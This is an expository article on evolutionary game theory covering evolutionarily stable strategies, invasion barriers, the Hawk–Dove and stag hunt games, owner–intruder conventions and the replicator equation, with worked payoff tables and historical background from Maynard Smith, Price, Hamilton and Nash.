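# Replicator dynamics, evolutionarily stable strategies and invasion analysis

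## What an evolutionary game model contains

Evolutionary game theory is a branch of mathematics that studies large populations in which the success of each behavior depends on how common the other behaviors are. The biologist John Maynard Smith founded it in the early 1970s to explain why animals of the same species often settle conflicts by display rather than by injury. Economists took it up in the late 1980s, and Sandholm's *Evolutionary Game Theory* lists later uses in sociology, computer science and transport research.

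Evolutionary game models vary a lot in their mathematics, but they all contain a game, a large population that plays it, a description of who meets whom, the number of individuals that behave in each way, and a rule for how payoffs change those numbers.

### The game

A game, in the technical sense, is any situation in which what one party gets depends on what the other does. A strategy is a rule of behaviour for that situation. The payoff matrix A is a table whose entry a_ij gives what strategy i earns when it meets strategy j. One table is enough as long as the game is symmetric, meaning that both parties have the same options and the same payoffs. (A buyer and a seller would need a table each.)

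The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) has a very small example:

| | against S1 | against S2 |
|---|---|---|
| S1 earns | 2 | 1 |
| S2 earns | 1 | 1 |

A strategy i is a Nash equilibrium of a symmetric game if no other strategy j earns more against i than i earns against itself, that is, if a_ii ≥ a_ji for every j. S1 is a Nash equilibrium because against S1 it earns 2 and S2 earns 1. S2 is also a Nash equilibrium because both strategies earn 1 against S2. An equilibrium is strict if every other strategy earns less against it than it earns against itself, so only S1 is strict.

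The distinction hardly matters for two people who play once, but it does for a population. Suppose everyone uses S2 and a few individuals start using S1. They lose nothing against the majority and earn 2 each when they meet each other, so S2 can decline even though it is a Nash equilibrium. Maynard Smith called a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once common, it drives out any sufficiently rare mutant. This condition is stronger than Nash equilibrium but weaker than strict Nash equilibrium.

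In either kind of equilibrium, all players may earn less than they would under another outcome. In Sandholm's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn 1 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator earns 3 and the cooperator earns 0. Mutual defection is a strict equilibrium, even though both players would earn more if they both cooperated.

Some games have no equilibrium of this simple kind. The standard example is the Hawk–Dove game, which Maynard Smith and George Price devised to model animal fights. A Hawk escalates until someone gets hurt, while a Dove displays and runs if its opponent escalates. Suppose winning the contested territory adds 2 to an animal's payoff and an injury subtracts 3, the values in Hilbe's lecture notes *Introduction to Game Theory*. When two Hawks fight, each is equally likely to gain 2 or lose 3, so its average payoff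 is −0.5.

| | against Hawk | against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk earns | −0.5 | 2 |
| Dove earns | 0 | 1 |

The best reply to Hawk is Dove and the best reply to Dove is Hawk, so neither is a best reply to itself. A player may however randomise, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. Against an opponent who plays Hawk with probability p, Hawk earns 2 − 2.5p on average and Dove earns 1 − p. The two are equal at p = 2/3. Against that particular opponent everything earns the same, so playing Hawk two times in three is a best reply to itself and hence a Nash equilibrium. For the same reason it cannot be strict. (One party fighting while the other yields would also be an equilibrium, but in a symmetric game nothing tells the two which of them should yield.)

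### Players who choose, types that do not

The players described so far could be two people deciding what to do, but then we must assume a lot about them. Hilbe points out that they have to know they are in a game, understand its rules and try to do well, and that in some games each must also know that the other is rational, know that the other knows it, and so on without end.

Individuals in an evolutionary game model follow a strategy rather than choosing one. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) describes populations whose members are "all programmed to use some strategy". The members that use the same strategy form a type. If Hawks do badly, none of them decides to become a Dove, but there are fewer Hawks later on. A strategy can include conditions and responses, since Maynard Smith's definition, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Evolution and Theory of Games*,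 covers what an animal will do in any situation it may meet. *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sigmund, 2011) allows individuals to inherit their programs, learn them or acquire them in any other way.

When a player chooses a strategy, the payoff is a utility, a score that reflects the player's preferences, which may include concern for the other party. When the actor is an inherited type, the payoff is instead fitness, meaning average reproductive success, which nobody has to want.

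The mixed equilibrium also gains a second interpretation. Two thirds Hawk can mean that an animal escalates in two thirds of its contests, or that two thirds of the animals in a population always escalate. Sigmund uses the same symbol for both and admits that this is an abuse of notation. A randomly chosen opponent is equally likely to escalate in either case, but the two populations may respond differently to a newcomer.

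### Shares, meetings and average payoffs

The population state is the list of shares x_1, ..., x_n of the types, which sum to one. If individuals meet at random, the chance that the next opponent is of type j is just x_j. The expected payoff of type i is then

a_i1·x_1 + a_i2·x_2 + ... + a_in·x_n,

and the population average is the sum of these payoffs, each weighted by the type's own share. For the Hawk–Dove game above:

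| Share of Hawks | Hawk's payoff | Dove's payoff | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.90 | 0.985 |
| two thirds | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 90% | −0.25 | 0.10 | −0.215 |

Hawks do well when they are scarce and badly when they are common. Payoffs depend on each type's share of the population, which in turn changes with the payoffs. Hofbauer and Sigmund take this feedback to be the real subject of the theory. In the last column, a population of Doves alone averages 1, three times the average at the point where the types balance. Nothing in the model pushes a population toward the state with the highest average payoff.

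Pairwise meetings are the simplest arrangement, but in some games an individual has no single opponent. A driver's travel time, for example, depends on how many people take each road. Biologists call such cases "playing the field". The payoff is still a function of the population state, but in general it is not a weighted sum of table entries.

### From payoffs to new shares

The remaining part is a rule for how the shares of strategies change, and the most direct rule is based on offspring counts. Suppose each individual leaves a baseline of F offspring, plus additional offspring equal to its payoff. If a share x of N individuals are Hawks, and each Hawk leaves W_H offspring, the next generation contains N·x·W_H Hawks. Its total size is N·W, where W is the average number of offspring per individual, so the new share of Hawks is x·W_H / W.

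If 10% of the population are Hawks and the baseline F is 5, Hawks leave 6.75 offspring against an average of 5.985, and their share rises to about 11.3%. With F = 50, it rises only to 10.15%. The baseline strongly affects how fast the shares change, but not which type gains. Mathematicians usually prefer the replicator equation, a continuous-time relative of this rule in which a type's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average.

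Strategies can spread by imitation as well as by reproduction. Hilbe simulates 200 individuals, 20 of them Hawks at the start. At each step, one individual compares its expected payoff with that of a randomly chosen role model and copies the role model if the role model's payoff is higher. Within a thousand steps, without any births or deaths, the share of Hawks rises to about two thirds and stays near that level. Imitation and reproduction can therefore lead to the same mix of strategies, at least in this game, though Hilbe warns that there are exceptions.

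### Five assumptions

Getting from a payoff table to a forecast takes five assumptions about reproduction and interaction.

1. *Offspring copy the parent exactly.* In the textbook case, as Jörgen Weibull put it at the Nobel seminar that Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, recorded, reproduction is asexual and each offspring inherits its parent's strategy. Sex spoils this. At the same seminar Reinhard Selten recalled a finding by the geneticist P. A. P. Moran from the 1960s: where two genes shape a trait together, recombination pulls good combinations apart, and the average fitness of a population can fall for generations.

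2. *Growth depends on payoff in the game.* Whatever else affects reproduction must be the same for all types, so that it can go into the baseline. The payoff must also count copies of the thing that carries the strategy, which is easy to get wrong. Hamilton (1967), in *Extraordinary Sex Ratios*, worked out what happens if a mutant Y chromosome always wins the race to fertilise. Its carriers have only sons. Starting from one male in a thousand, and with two offspring per mother, the mutant spreads until the expected number of females in the fifteenth generation is below one and the population dies out. Anyone who scored that chromosome by the good of the species, or even by its carriers' grandchildren, would have predicted the wrong outcome.

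3. *New variants are rare, random and, in some models, small.* A mutant is rare if it starts at a tiny share, so that nearly everyone it meets is a resident, a user of the established strategy. Many models also need mutations to be infrequent, which gives the population time to settle between them. Selten and Peter Hammerstein compared such a population to a streetcar that waits at one stop after another until a new mutation moves it on. "Random" means that variants do not arise because they would pay. Smallness comes in only for traits that vary by degree, such as body size.

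4. *Individuals meet at random.* This is what allows a type's share to stand in for the chance of meeting it. If offspring stay close to their parents, a mutant that is rare in the whole population may be common in its own neighbourhood and deal mostly with its own kind. Sigmund (2002), in *William D. Hamilton's Work in Evolutionary Game Theory*, makes this point about the very idea of a rare invader, which suits large, well-mixed populations much better than structured ones.

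5. *The population is so large that chance averages out.* At 10% Hawks a single encounter brings a Hawk 2, or now and then −3, around a mean of 1.75. Averaged over 20 Hawks with one encounter each, the result still wobbles by about 0.24 either way. Over 20,000 Hawks the wobble is below 0.01, and the calculation can ignore it. Strictly, shares that change smoothly in time require an infinite population, or else an average over many populations. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm, in *Agent-based models vs ODE models*, give the practical version for agents who revise their strategies: the smooth equation approximates a finite population well when the population is large and each agent seldom revises. The encounters must also be largely independent. Extra individuals are no protection against an accident that strikes all of them at once.

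A model can omit one of these, but the omission changes which conclusions follow. Hilbe's imitators have no offspring, and Hamilton's formula for insect sex ratios, discussed below, comes from dropping the assumption that individuals meet at random.

### Forerunners before 1973

The population interpretation of equilibrium is nearly as old as the concept itself. John Nash described it in his 1950 Princeton doctoral thesis, where he called it the "mass action" interpretation (starting on p. 21). He imagines a population of participants for each position in the game, matched at random. The participants need not understand the game, but they "accumulate empirical information on the relative advantages of the various pure strategies". If the frequencies of the strategies are stable and the participants have learned from experience which strategies do best, they use only those with the highest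 payoff, which is the condition for an equilibrium.

The argument is short because Nash assumes that the frequencies are stable, which is the hard part to establish. He therefore shows where a population can rest but gives no reason to think that it will get there. Hardly anyone had the chance to object, because *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) presented the equilibrium without this passage, which by Harold Kuhn's account appears in none of Nash's other publications.

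Biologists approached the subject separately. In 1930 R. A. Fisher explained why most species produce about as many males as females. If males are scarce, a son has better mating prospects than a daughter, so parents inclined to have sons get more grandchildren, and the inclination spreads until the advantage is gone. This argument is fully frequency-dependent but uses no game theory. At the start of the 1960s Richard Lewontin applied game theory to evolution, but he modeled whole species as playing against nature. Sigmund (2005), in *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory*, judged that this approach still lacked the essential ingredient, competition within a population.

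Hamilton put the two together. He considered insects whose females lay eggs on isolated hosts, n mothers to a host. The young mate where they hatch, and only the daughters fly off, so brothers compete largely with one another. What fraction of sons should a mother produce? Suppose the other mothers produce a fraction c and she produces x, and count each brood as 1. The host then holds S = x + (n − 1)c males and n − S females. Her success is her own daughters plus the matings that her sons obtain:

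(1 − x) + x·(n − S)/S.

At x = c the slope of this expression is (n − 1)/(nc) − 2. A mother does better with slightly more sons when the slope is positive and with slightly fewer when it is negative. The slope is zero at c = (n − 1)/(2n). With two mothers per host, a quarter of each mother's offspring should be sons. With ten mothers the proportion is 45%, and with many it approaches Fisher's half. For a lone mother the formula gives zero, which Hamilton interpreted as just enough sons to fertilise her daughters. He found males to be as scarce as this predicts among small insects and mites in which brothers regularly mate with sisters.

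Hamilton called such a ratio "unbeatable". He explained the word in passing, for the related case where the Y chromosome controls the ratio, saying that the unbeatable version has an advantage over any other, whatever their starting frequencies. He was satisfied that this was true but had not strictly proved it.

Being unbeatable is a severe standard, because a strategy must defeat its rivals however common they are. Suppose hunting hare always earns 2, while hunting stag earns 3 if the partner joins in and 0 otherwise. Both strategies are strict equilibria, so a few stag hunters cannot invade a population of hare hunters. But stag hunters would take over if they began with more than two thirds of the population, so hunting hare is not unbeatable. Hunting stag is not unbeatable either, because hare hunters would take over if they began with more than one third. In 1973 Maynard Smith and Price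 proposed a weaker condition, which required a strategy to defeat its rivals only while they were rare.

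## Strategies that no rare mutant can invade (1973–1982)

The weaker condition came from work on why animals often fight with restraint. In many snake species, males wrestle for a mate without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash antlers furiously, but hold off when an opponent turns away and exposes his flank. The Arabian oryx has horns so long and swept back that two males have to kneel to fight with them. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked why natural selection has so often failed to produce efficient weapons and males that use them fully, given that the winner of such a contest tends to leave more offspring than the loser.

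The standard explanation for restrained fighting at the time was that all-out fighting would injure too many animals and so endanger the species. Maynard Smith and Price doubted that this fully explained it, because restrained fighting is common, while selection between groups is effective only in rather special circumstances. They looked for an advantage to the restrained individual.

The idea was originally Price's. As Sigmund tells it, Price sent *Nature* a manuscript in 1970 arguing that animals that retaliate could have an advantage in conflicts within their species. Maynard Smith saw its merits but could not recommend it because it was far too long for the journal. He then spent three months in Chicago working out a formal definition of stability. When he began writing this up, he discovered that Price had never published his idea and had moved on to something else. The two ended up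 writing the paper together. Maynard Smith had already written in 1972 that "the credit should go to Dr Price and not to me", in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory*.

### The computer contests

In the simulated contests, two animals take turns. On each turn, an animal can use a conventional tactic such as wrestling, use a dangerous one such as biting, or retreat and lose the contest. A dangerous move has a 10% chance of causing serious injury, and a seriously injured animal always retreats. An animal gains 60 points for winning, and loses 100 for a serious injury and 2 for each scratch. An animal that avoids serious injury also gains up to 20 points for the time and energy saved by a short contest.

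Maynard Smith and Price programmed five strategies:

- *Mouse* never makes a dangerous move and retreats as soon as it receives one.
- *Hawk* makes only dangerous moves until it wins or gets seriously hurt.
- *Bully* starts with a dangerous move and keeps going if the opponent stays conventional, but retreats if the opponent hits back twice.
- *Retaliator* fights conventionally and answers a dangerous move with another.
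- *Prober-Retaliator* does the same, except that about one time in twenty it tries an unprovoked dangerous move. It carries on if the opponent lets it and stops if the opponent hits back.

They ran 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen possible pairings. Each row of the table shows what the five strategies earn on average against one kind of opponent.

| Opponent | Mouse earns | Hawk earns | Bully earns | Retaliator earns | Prober-Retaliator earns |
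|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 29.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 29.0 | 56.7 |
| Hawk | 19.5 | −19.5 | 4.9 | −22.3 | −20.1 |
| Bully | 19.5 | 74.6 | 41.5 | 57.1 | 59.4 |
| Retaliator | 29.0 | −18.1 | 11.9 | 29.0 | 26.9 |
| Prober-Retaliator | 17.2 | −18.9 | 11.2 | 23.1 | 21.9 |

The test of a strategy is to compare the payoffs in the row where it is the opponent. In a population of Hawks, nearly every opponent is a Hawk. Against a Hawk, Mouse earns 19.5 while Hawk loses 19.5, so Hawk is not stable. Mouse and Bully also fail, because a Hawk does very well against either. In the Retaliator row, no strategy earns more than the 29.0 that Retaliator itself earns. Prober-Retaliator only just fails the test. Maynard Smith and Price concluded that the population would end up mainly as Retaliators and Prober-Retaliators, both of which usually fight with restraint.

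They also reported conditions that would overturn the result. If a dangerous move injures the opponent 90% of the time, striking first is advantageous and Hawk becomes stable. Hawk also becomes stable if retreating unhurt reduces fitness as much as a serious injury does, as it might for an animal that gets only one fight in its life.

In the table, Retaliator and Mouse earn the same against each other because neither starts a dangerous exchange, so nothing stops Mice from accumulating among Retaliators. Prober-Retaliator exploits Mice, and once Mice exceed 7% of the population, it earns more than Retaliator and replaces it as the main type.

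The other complication came to light two years later, when Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) reported in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* that Gale and Eaves had found a second stable outcome for the same strategies, a mixture of Hawks and Bullies. The payoffs in the table confirm this. With about 58% Hawks and 42% Bullies, both types earn 20.4, and none of the other three earns more than Mouse's 19.5. In that population, a third of all contests are fights between two Hawks. Maynard Smith and Price therefore overstated their result when they wrote that their simulation "emphatically" showed the superiority of limited war. The simulation shows that restraint can persist without any benefit to the species, but a population that started out violent could have stayed violent.

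### The definition and the invasion barrier

Write E(J, I) for what strategy J earns against strategy I. Suppose that nearly everyone uses I and a small share ε of the population are mutants using J. Anyone's next opponent is a mutant with probability ε, so the average payoffs are

resident: (1 − ε)·E(I, I) + ε·E(I, J)

mutant: (1 − ε)·E(J, I) + ε·E(J, J).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the residents' advantage:

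(1 − ε)·[E(I, I) − E(J, I)] + ε·[E(I, J) − E(J, J)].

If ε is small enough, the first bracket settles the sign of the whole expression, unless that bracket is zero. Then only the second one is left. I is therefore an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, if two conditions hold for every other strategy J. Hofbauer and Sigmund give them convenient names:

1. *Equilibrium condition:* E(I, I) ≥ E(J, I). No mutant does better against the residents than they do against each other.
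2. *Stability condition:* if E(I, I) = E(J, I), then E(I, J) > E(J, J). A mutant that ties against residents must do worse than they do when the opponent is another mutant.

The equilibrium condition makes I a Nash equilibrium. Maynard Smith and Price added the stability condition because a mutant that does as well against I as I itself does can become more common by chance, until mutants often meet one another. By this standard Retaliator is not an ESS, although they called it one, because Mouse does as well as Retaliator against both Retaliators and Mice. A later section covers such strategies.

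The same expression gives the invasion barrier, the share below which a mutant dies out. Suppose residents earn g more than mutants against a resident, while mutants earn h more than residents against a mutant. The residents' advantage is then (1 − ε)·g − ε·h, which is positive as long as

ε < g/(g + h).

If h is zero or negative, the mutants lose however many of them there are.

Each mutant has its own barrier, and mixed strategies make infinitely many mutants possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Josef Hofbauer and colleagues proved in 1979 that in games with a finite payoff table, every ESS has one positive barrier that works against all single mutants. Without such a shared barrier, some mutants could face barriers arbitrarily close to zero, and no population would be safe in practice.

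### Hawks and Doves

Maynard Smith and Parker reduced the fighting problem to two options, escalating and displaying, and so arrived at the two-by-two table that biologists now call Hawk–Dove. If the prize is V and an injury costs C, two Hawks average (V − C)/2 each, a Hawk takes V from a Dove, who gets 0, and two Doves average V/2. With V = 2 and C = 4 (a slightly worse injury than in the earlier example) the payoffs are:

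| | against Hawk | against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk earns | −1 | 2 |
| Dove earns | 0 | 1 |

Each pure strategy is again the best reply to the other, so neither is an ESS. The only candidate is the mixture against which Hawk and Dove earn the same payoff. With these payoffs, the mixture escalates half the time. In general, it escalates with probability V/C, where V is the value of the prize and C is the loss from injury. If V is greater than C, everyone should escalate.

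Against a resident who escalates half the time, every strategy earns 0.5. The equilibrium condition therefore holds, but only as a tie, and everything depends on the stability condition. Take a mutant who escalates with some other probability q. Against this mutant the resident earns 1.5 − 2q, while the mutant earns 1 − 2q² against its own kind. The difference is

2·(q − 1/2)²,

which is positive for every q other than 1/2. Mutants who always escalate lose 1 point when they meet each other, where a resident would lose only half a point. Mutants who never escalate get 1 point from each other, but a resident gets 1.5 from them. Since the mutants only tie against residents and do worse against mutants, they lose ground at any share, and this ESS has no barrier short of the whole population.

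Maynard Smith and Price also considered animals that cannot injure each other, so whoever displays longer wins. The winner gets a prize v, and both animals lose fitness as the contest goes on. No fixed time limit is stable. If everyone gives up at the same moment, a mutant who lasts slightly longer wins every contest, and if waiting that long loses each animal more than half the prize, a mutant who gives up at once also does better. The ESS is to choose a limit at random, so that the fitness x lost by waiting that long follows the exponential density (1/v)·e^(−x/v). An animal following it is equally likely to give up in the next minute however long the contest has lasted. On average, the two contestants' combined loss equals v.

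Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, inferred that contests of this kind should vary a lot in length and that animals should not reveal how long they mean to continue. The best evidence he knew of came from Siamese fighting fish, whose contests differ widely in length, with the eventual winner and loser behaving alike until close to the end. This evidence covers only one species, and the study dates from 1968, before anyone had a model to test.

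### Two stable ways to hunt

Hawk–Dove has one ESS, but the stag hunt has two. Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt* (2001) uses payoffs of 3 for hunting hare, 4 for hunting stag together and 0 for hunting stag alone.

In a population of stag hunters, a stag hunter earns 4 against a resident and a hare hunter earns 3, so g = 1. Against a hare hunter, another hare hunter earns 3 and a stag hunter earns 0, so h = 3. The barrier is 1/(1 + 3) = 1/4. When 20% of the population hunts hare, stag hunters average 3.2, more than the hare hunters' 3, so the hare hunters decline. At 30%, stag hunters average only 2.8, so they decline instead. In a population of hare hunters, g = 3 and h = 1, so stag hunters die out unless they make up more than 3/4 of the population.

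A mutant that hunts hare half the time adds half as much hare hunting to the population as a pure hare hunter does, so the barrier against it is 1/2. The barrier is lowest against the pure hare hunter, at 1/4, so stag hunters resist any mutant whose share of the population is below 1/4.

Both populations are evolutionarily stable, although everyone is better off in the one that hunts stag. The barriers measure how hard each is to leave. Skyrms points out that if small chance shocks keep disturbing the population, it spends almost all its time hunting hare, because a quarter of the population must switch by chance to move it from stag to hare, and three quarters to move it back.

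### Games without a stable strategy

Every game with a finite payoff table has a Nash equilibrium, but some have no ESS. In an appendix to Maynard Smith's 1974 paper, the mathematician John Haigh showed that a game without an ESS must have at least three strategies, apart from the trivial case in which two strategies always earn equal payoffs. In any other two-strategy game, either at least one strategy resists invasion once common, or each does better than the other when rare and a mixture is stable, as in Hawk–Dove.

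Three strategies can beat one another in a cycle. In Rock–Scissors–Paper, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, no pure strategy is stable because another one beats it. The only equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. A mutant that always plays Rock earns 0 against this mixture, the same as the mixture earns against itself. Stability therefore requires the mixture to earn strictly more against the mutant than the mutant earns against itself. Both earn 0, so the mixture is not evolutionarily stable.

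Haigh's own example is worse than a tie:

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 earns | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Strategy 2 earns | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Strategy 3 earns | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Here strategy 2 invades strategy 1, 3 invades 2, and 1 invades 3. The equilibrium mixture plays 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 11/37, 17/37 and 9/37. The mixture earns about 2.2 against a mutant that always plays 3, but the mutant earns 3 against its own kind, so it can spread. Maynard Smith reported a computer simulation of such a game in which the population cycled without settling.

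A game whose strategies beat each other in a circle can still have an ESS. If a win in Rock–Scissors–Paper brings 2 and a loss brings −1, the even mixture earns 1/3 against Rock, while Rock earns 0 against itself, and the mixture is stable. In 1974 Maynard Smith said that every game he had thought of as a model of something biological had at least one ESS. Decades later, biologists found that male lizards of the species *Uta stansburiana* play a game with the structure of Rock–Scissors–Paper. Sigmund recalls that Maynard Smith was delighted by the discovery.

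### Owners and intruders

At the Hawk–Dove equilibrium with V = 2 and C = 4, a quarter of all contests are fights between two escalating animals. Geritz (2011) writes in *Evolution and the Theory of Games* that real animals fight less than such models predict. A likely reason is that contestants are rarely in the same position, because one of them has usually reached the resource first.

Suppose that each animal is the owner of the territory in half its contests and the intruder in the other half, that both contestants know which is which, and that ownership affects neither the prize nor the chance of winning a fight. A strategy must now specify what to do in each role. If the residents escalate as owners and retreat as intruders, the payoffs against them are:

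| Strategy | as owner | as intruder | average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk as owner, Dove as intruder (resident) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| always Hawk | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| always Dove | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Dove as owner, Hawk as intruder | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Every alternative earns less against this convention, so it is a strict equilibrium and therefore an ESS. The opposite convention, under which the owner always gives way, is stable for the same reason. In either population nobody gets hurt and everyone has an average payoff of 1, twice the average in the half-and-half mixture. Maynard Smith compared the arrangement to tossing a coin.

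The mixture is no longer an ESS. An animal that follows the owner convention earns 0.5 against the mixture, as every strategy does. But two such animals average 1 when they meet, while the mixture averages only 0.5 against animals that follow the convention.

In 1980 Reinhard Selten proved that evolutionarily stable strategies must be pure whenever two opponents always have different roles, even if they are not fully informed about each other's roles. *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts* (Selten, 1988) reprints the proof. For the simpler case in which both know the roles for certain, Geritz gives a short proof that an ESS and a strict equilibrium are the same.

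Suppose a mutant behaves like the residents as an owner but differently as an intruder, and earns the same payoff as a resident intruder against a resident owner. Normally, residents could still resist the mutant if mutants did badly against each other. But when two of these mutants meet, one is the owner and behaves exactly like a resident, so the mutant intruder gets the same payoff as it would against a resident. Residents therefore gain no advantage, and the tie remains. A strategy that allows any such tie is not evolutionarily stable. A player who randomises between two actions must earn the same from both, so mixed strategies always involve ties and cannot be stable.

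Outside biology, the same arrangement is called a correlated equilibrium. An outside signal assigns each player an action, and neither gains by choosing another. *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* proves that, where roles do not affect payoffs, the stable outcomes in Selten's model are exactly the strict, symmetric correlated equilibria.

Parker and Rubenstein, in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, find that either convention is stable only if animals do enough damage when they do fight. In the Hawk–Dove numbers, an intruder who challenges an owner averages −1 instead of the 0 it gets by retreating. If an injury subtracted only 1 from the payoff, the challenge would average +0.5 and intruders would stop retreating. Differences in strength also limit which conventions are stable. If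 the roles are "stronger" and "weaker" instead of owner and intruder, Geritz's formula implies that a convention under which the stronger animal gives way is stable only if that animal would win less than two thirds of the fights.

There is good evidence that ownership settles contests between animals, but weaker evidence about why. In an experiment by Hans Kummer, a male hamadryas baboon had fifteen minutes to bond with an unfamiliar female while a second male watched. The second male then avoided any conflict over her. When Kummer swapped the two males' roles and used another female, the other male gave way, so a difference in strength cannot explain the result. Perhaps the male who had bonded with the female had more to lose. In *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, Maynard Smith (1989) wrote that field workers had made great efforts to show that the prize is worth more to owners. This is only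 sometimes true, and he thought it usually irrelevant because ownership would settle the contest anyway.

That answer explains why either convention can last, but not why owners win so much more often than intruders. The social spider *Oecobius civitas* is the standard exception. A spider driven from its hole darts into a neighbour's web, and the neighbour leaves for another, so one intrusion can set off a series of moves.

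### What the definition leaves out

Explaining which convention a species has requires knowing where it started. Maynard Smith and Parker work through a case in which owners have more to gain. A population that ignores ownership at first will evolve toward the convention that favours owners, although the opposite convention would also be stable once established. They compare such alternatives to the different ways ostriches, antelopes and kangaroos move fast over open ground. The two conditions for an ESS describe a population that has already reached it. Later sections take up the separate questions of whether changing shares carry a population there and whether a trait can reach it by small steps. A strategy is also stable only relative to a list of alternatives, and adding a new one can make it unstable.

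The definition also considers only one mutant at a time. Suppose equal numbers of pure Hawks and pure Doves enter a Hawk–Dove population in which everyone escalates half the time. Half of all opponents still escalate, so residents, Hawks and Doves all earn 0.5 and selection removes none of them. If more Doves than Hawks enter, the Hawks earn more than the residents. *Evolutionary Stability Against Multiple Mutations (2012)* discusses failures of this kind and proposes a stricter definition. It also includes a theorem that a strategy that withstands every pair of mutants below a common barrier withstands any number m of them, although the guaranteed barrier shrinks to 1/m of its size.

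A strict equilibrium does not have this problem, because its residents get a higher payoff than each mutant by a definite margin. If the mutants are few enough, they cannot erase that margin, whatever mixture they arrive in.

Sexual reproduction is a more basic difficulty, because offspring that combine two parents' genes need not inherit either parent's strategy. Maynard Smith and Parker wrote that "nothing general can be said" about this case, though simulations suggested that a population gets as close to the ESS as its genetics allow. Biologists mostly kept ignoring the genes, a bet that Alan Grafen later named the phenotypic gambit.

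*Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* (Van Cleve, 2023) reviews the mathematics that has since partly justified the bet. When a single gene controls the behaviour, an ESS is also a stable state of the genetic model, provided that some combination of the existing gene variants can produce it, but often no combination can. For example, if animals with two copies of an "aggressive" variant escalate 40% of the time, those with one copy 20% and the rest never, no mixture of these animals can reach the ESS of 50%.

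New mutations can remove the obstacle. When 40% of opponents escalate, Hawk's payoff is 0.8 and Dove's is 0.6, so a new variant that makes its carriers more aggressive will spread. Ilan Eshel, Marcus Feldman and others proved a general version for large, randomly mating populations in which two genes affect the behaviour. If the population reaches a state that no new variant can invade, the behaviour in that state is an ESS. As in the streetcar picture, mutations must be rare enough for the population to settle between them.

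In a variable environment, genetic details can still change which strategy no mutant can invade. In one of Van Cleve's examples, one gene controls the mutation rate of another. If conditions switch every 50 generations and offspring always inherit the two genes together, the mutation rate that no mutant can invade is about 1 in 50. That rate falls as reproduction separates the genes more often, and at some point it drops abruptly to zero.

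## The replicator equation and the folk theorem (1978–1990)

In the mid-1970s, researchers could simulate particular games to see how a population behaves away from an ESS, but they had no general method. Taylor and Jonker (1978) introduced one, a differential equation, in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*.

They assumed asexual inheritance of pure strategies, and births that happen continuously rather than in separate generations. Let n_i be the number of individuals of type i, and N the size of the whole population. If type i multiplies at rate r_i, then dn_i/dt = r_i·n_i, and the whole population grows at the average rate r̄ = x_1·r_1 + ... + x_n·r_n. The share x_i is n_i/N. A quotient grows at the growth rate of its numerator minus that of its denominator, so

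dx_i/dt = x_i·(r_i − r̄).

Taylor and Jonker then set each type's growth rate equal to its payoff. Write (Ax)_i for the payoff of type i when the population state is x, and x·Ax for the population average. The result is the replicator equation:

dx_i/dt = x_i·[(Ax)_i − x·Ax].

Sandholm writes that Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund named the replicator equation in 1983, following Richard Dawkins, who had used "replicator" for anything that makes copies of itself. Sigmund's *A Survey of Replicator Equations* (1984) describes how the same equation arises in population genetics, ecology and the chemistry of self-copying molecules.

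Suppose that good weather adds the same amount b to every type's growth rate. The average also rises by b, so b cancels. This holds even if b changes over time or depends on how crowded the population is, so the equation applies to shrinking populations as well as growing ones. Adding a constant to one column of the payoff table also has no effect on how the shares change, because every type gains equally from meeting that opponent. Multiplying the whole table by ten only makes the shares change ten times as fast.

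Because the right-hand side contains the factor x_i, a type with share zero stays at zero, however high its payoff would be. A type that is present can become extremely rare, but its share never reaches zero. The equation therefore describes selection among existing types, and mutants must be added separately.

The ratio of two types is often easier to follow than their shares, because its growth rate is just the difference between their payoffs, and the average payoff cancels out. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the opening section, a defector earns 1 more than a cooperator whatever the mix of types, so the ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7, per unit of time. A population that starts with 99% cooperators is half defectors after 4.6 units. The average payoff, here 1 plus the share of cooperators, falls from 1.99 to 1.5 in that time and then continues toward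 1.

### Games with two strategies

With two strategies, a single number x, the share of strategy 1, describes the population. The equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)·[(Ax)_1 − (Ax)_2].

In Hawk–Dove with a prize of 2 and an injury of 4, a Hawk earns 2 − 3x and a Dove earns 1 − x, where x is the share of Hawks. The difference is 1 − 2x, so

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x).

Hawks increase when they are below half the population and decrease when they are above it. This equation has an exact solution:

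x(1 − x)/(1 − 2x)² = K·e^t,

where K is the value of the left-hand side at the start. If 1% of the population are Hawks at first, their share reaches 25% after 4.3 units of time and 49% after 11. A population that starts with 99% Hawks approaches one half from above at the same pace. The even mixture is therefore asymptotically stable: the population stays near it and returns after any small disturbance.

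Apart from ties, a two-strategy game can end in only three ways, depending on which strategies can invade each other:

| Can 1 invade 2? | Can 2 invade 1? | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | strategy 1 takes over | defection (1) and cooperation (2) |
| yes | yes | a stable mixture | Hawk and Dove |
| no | no | depends on the starting shares | stag and hare hunting |

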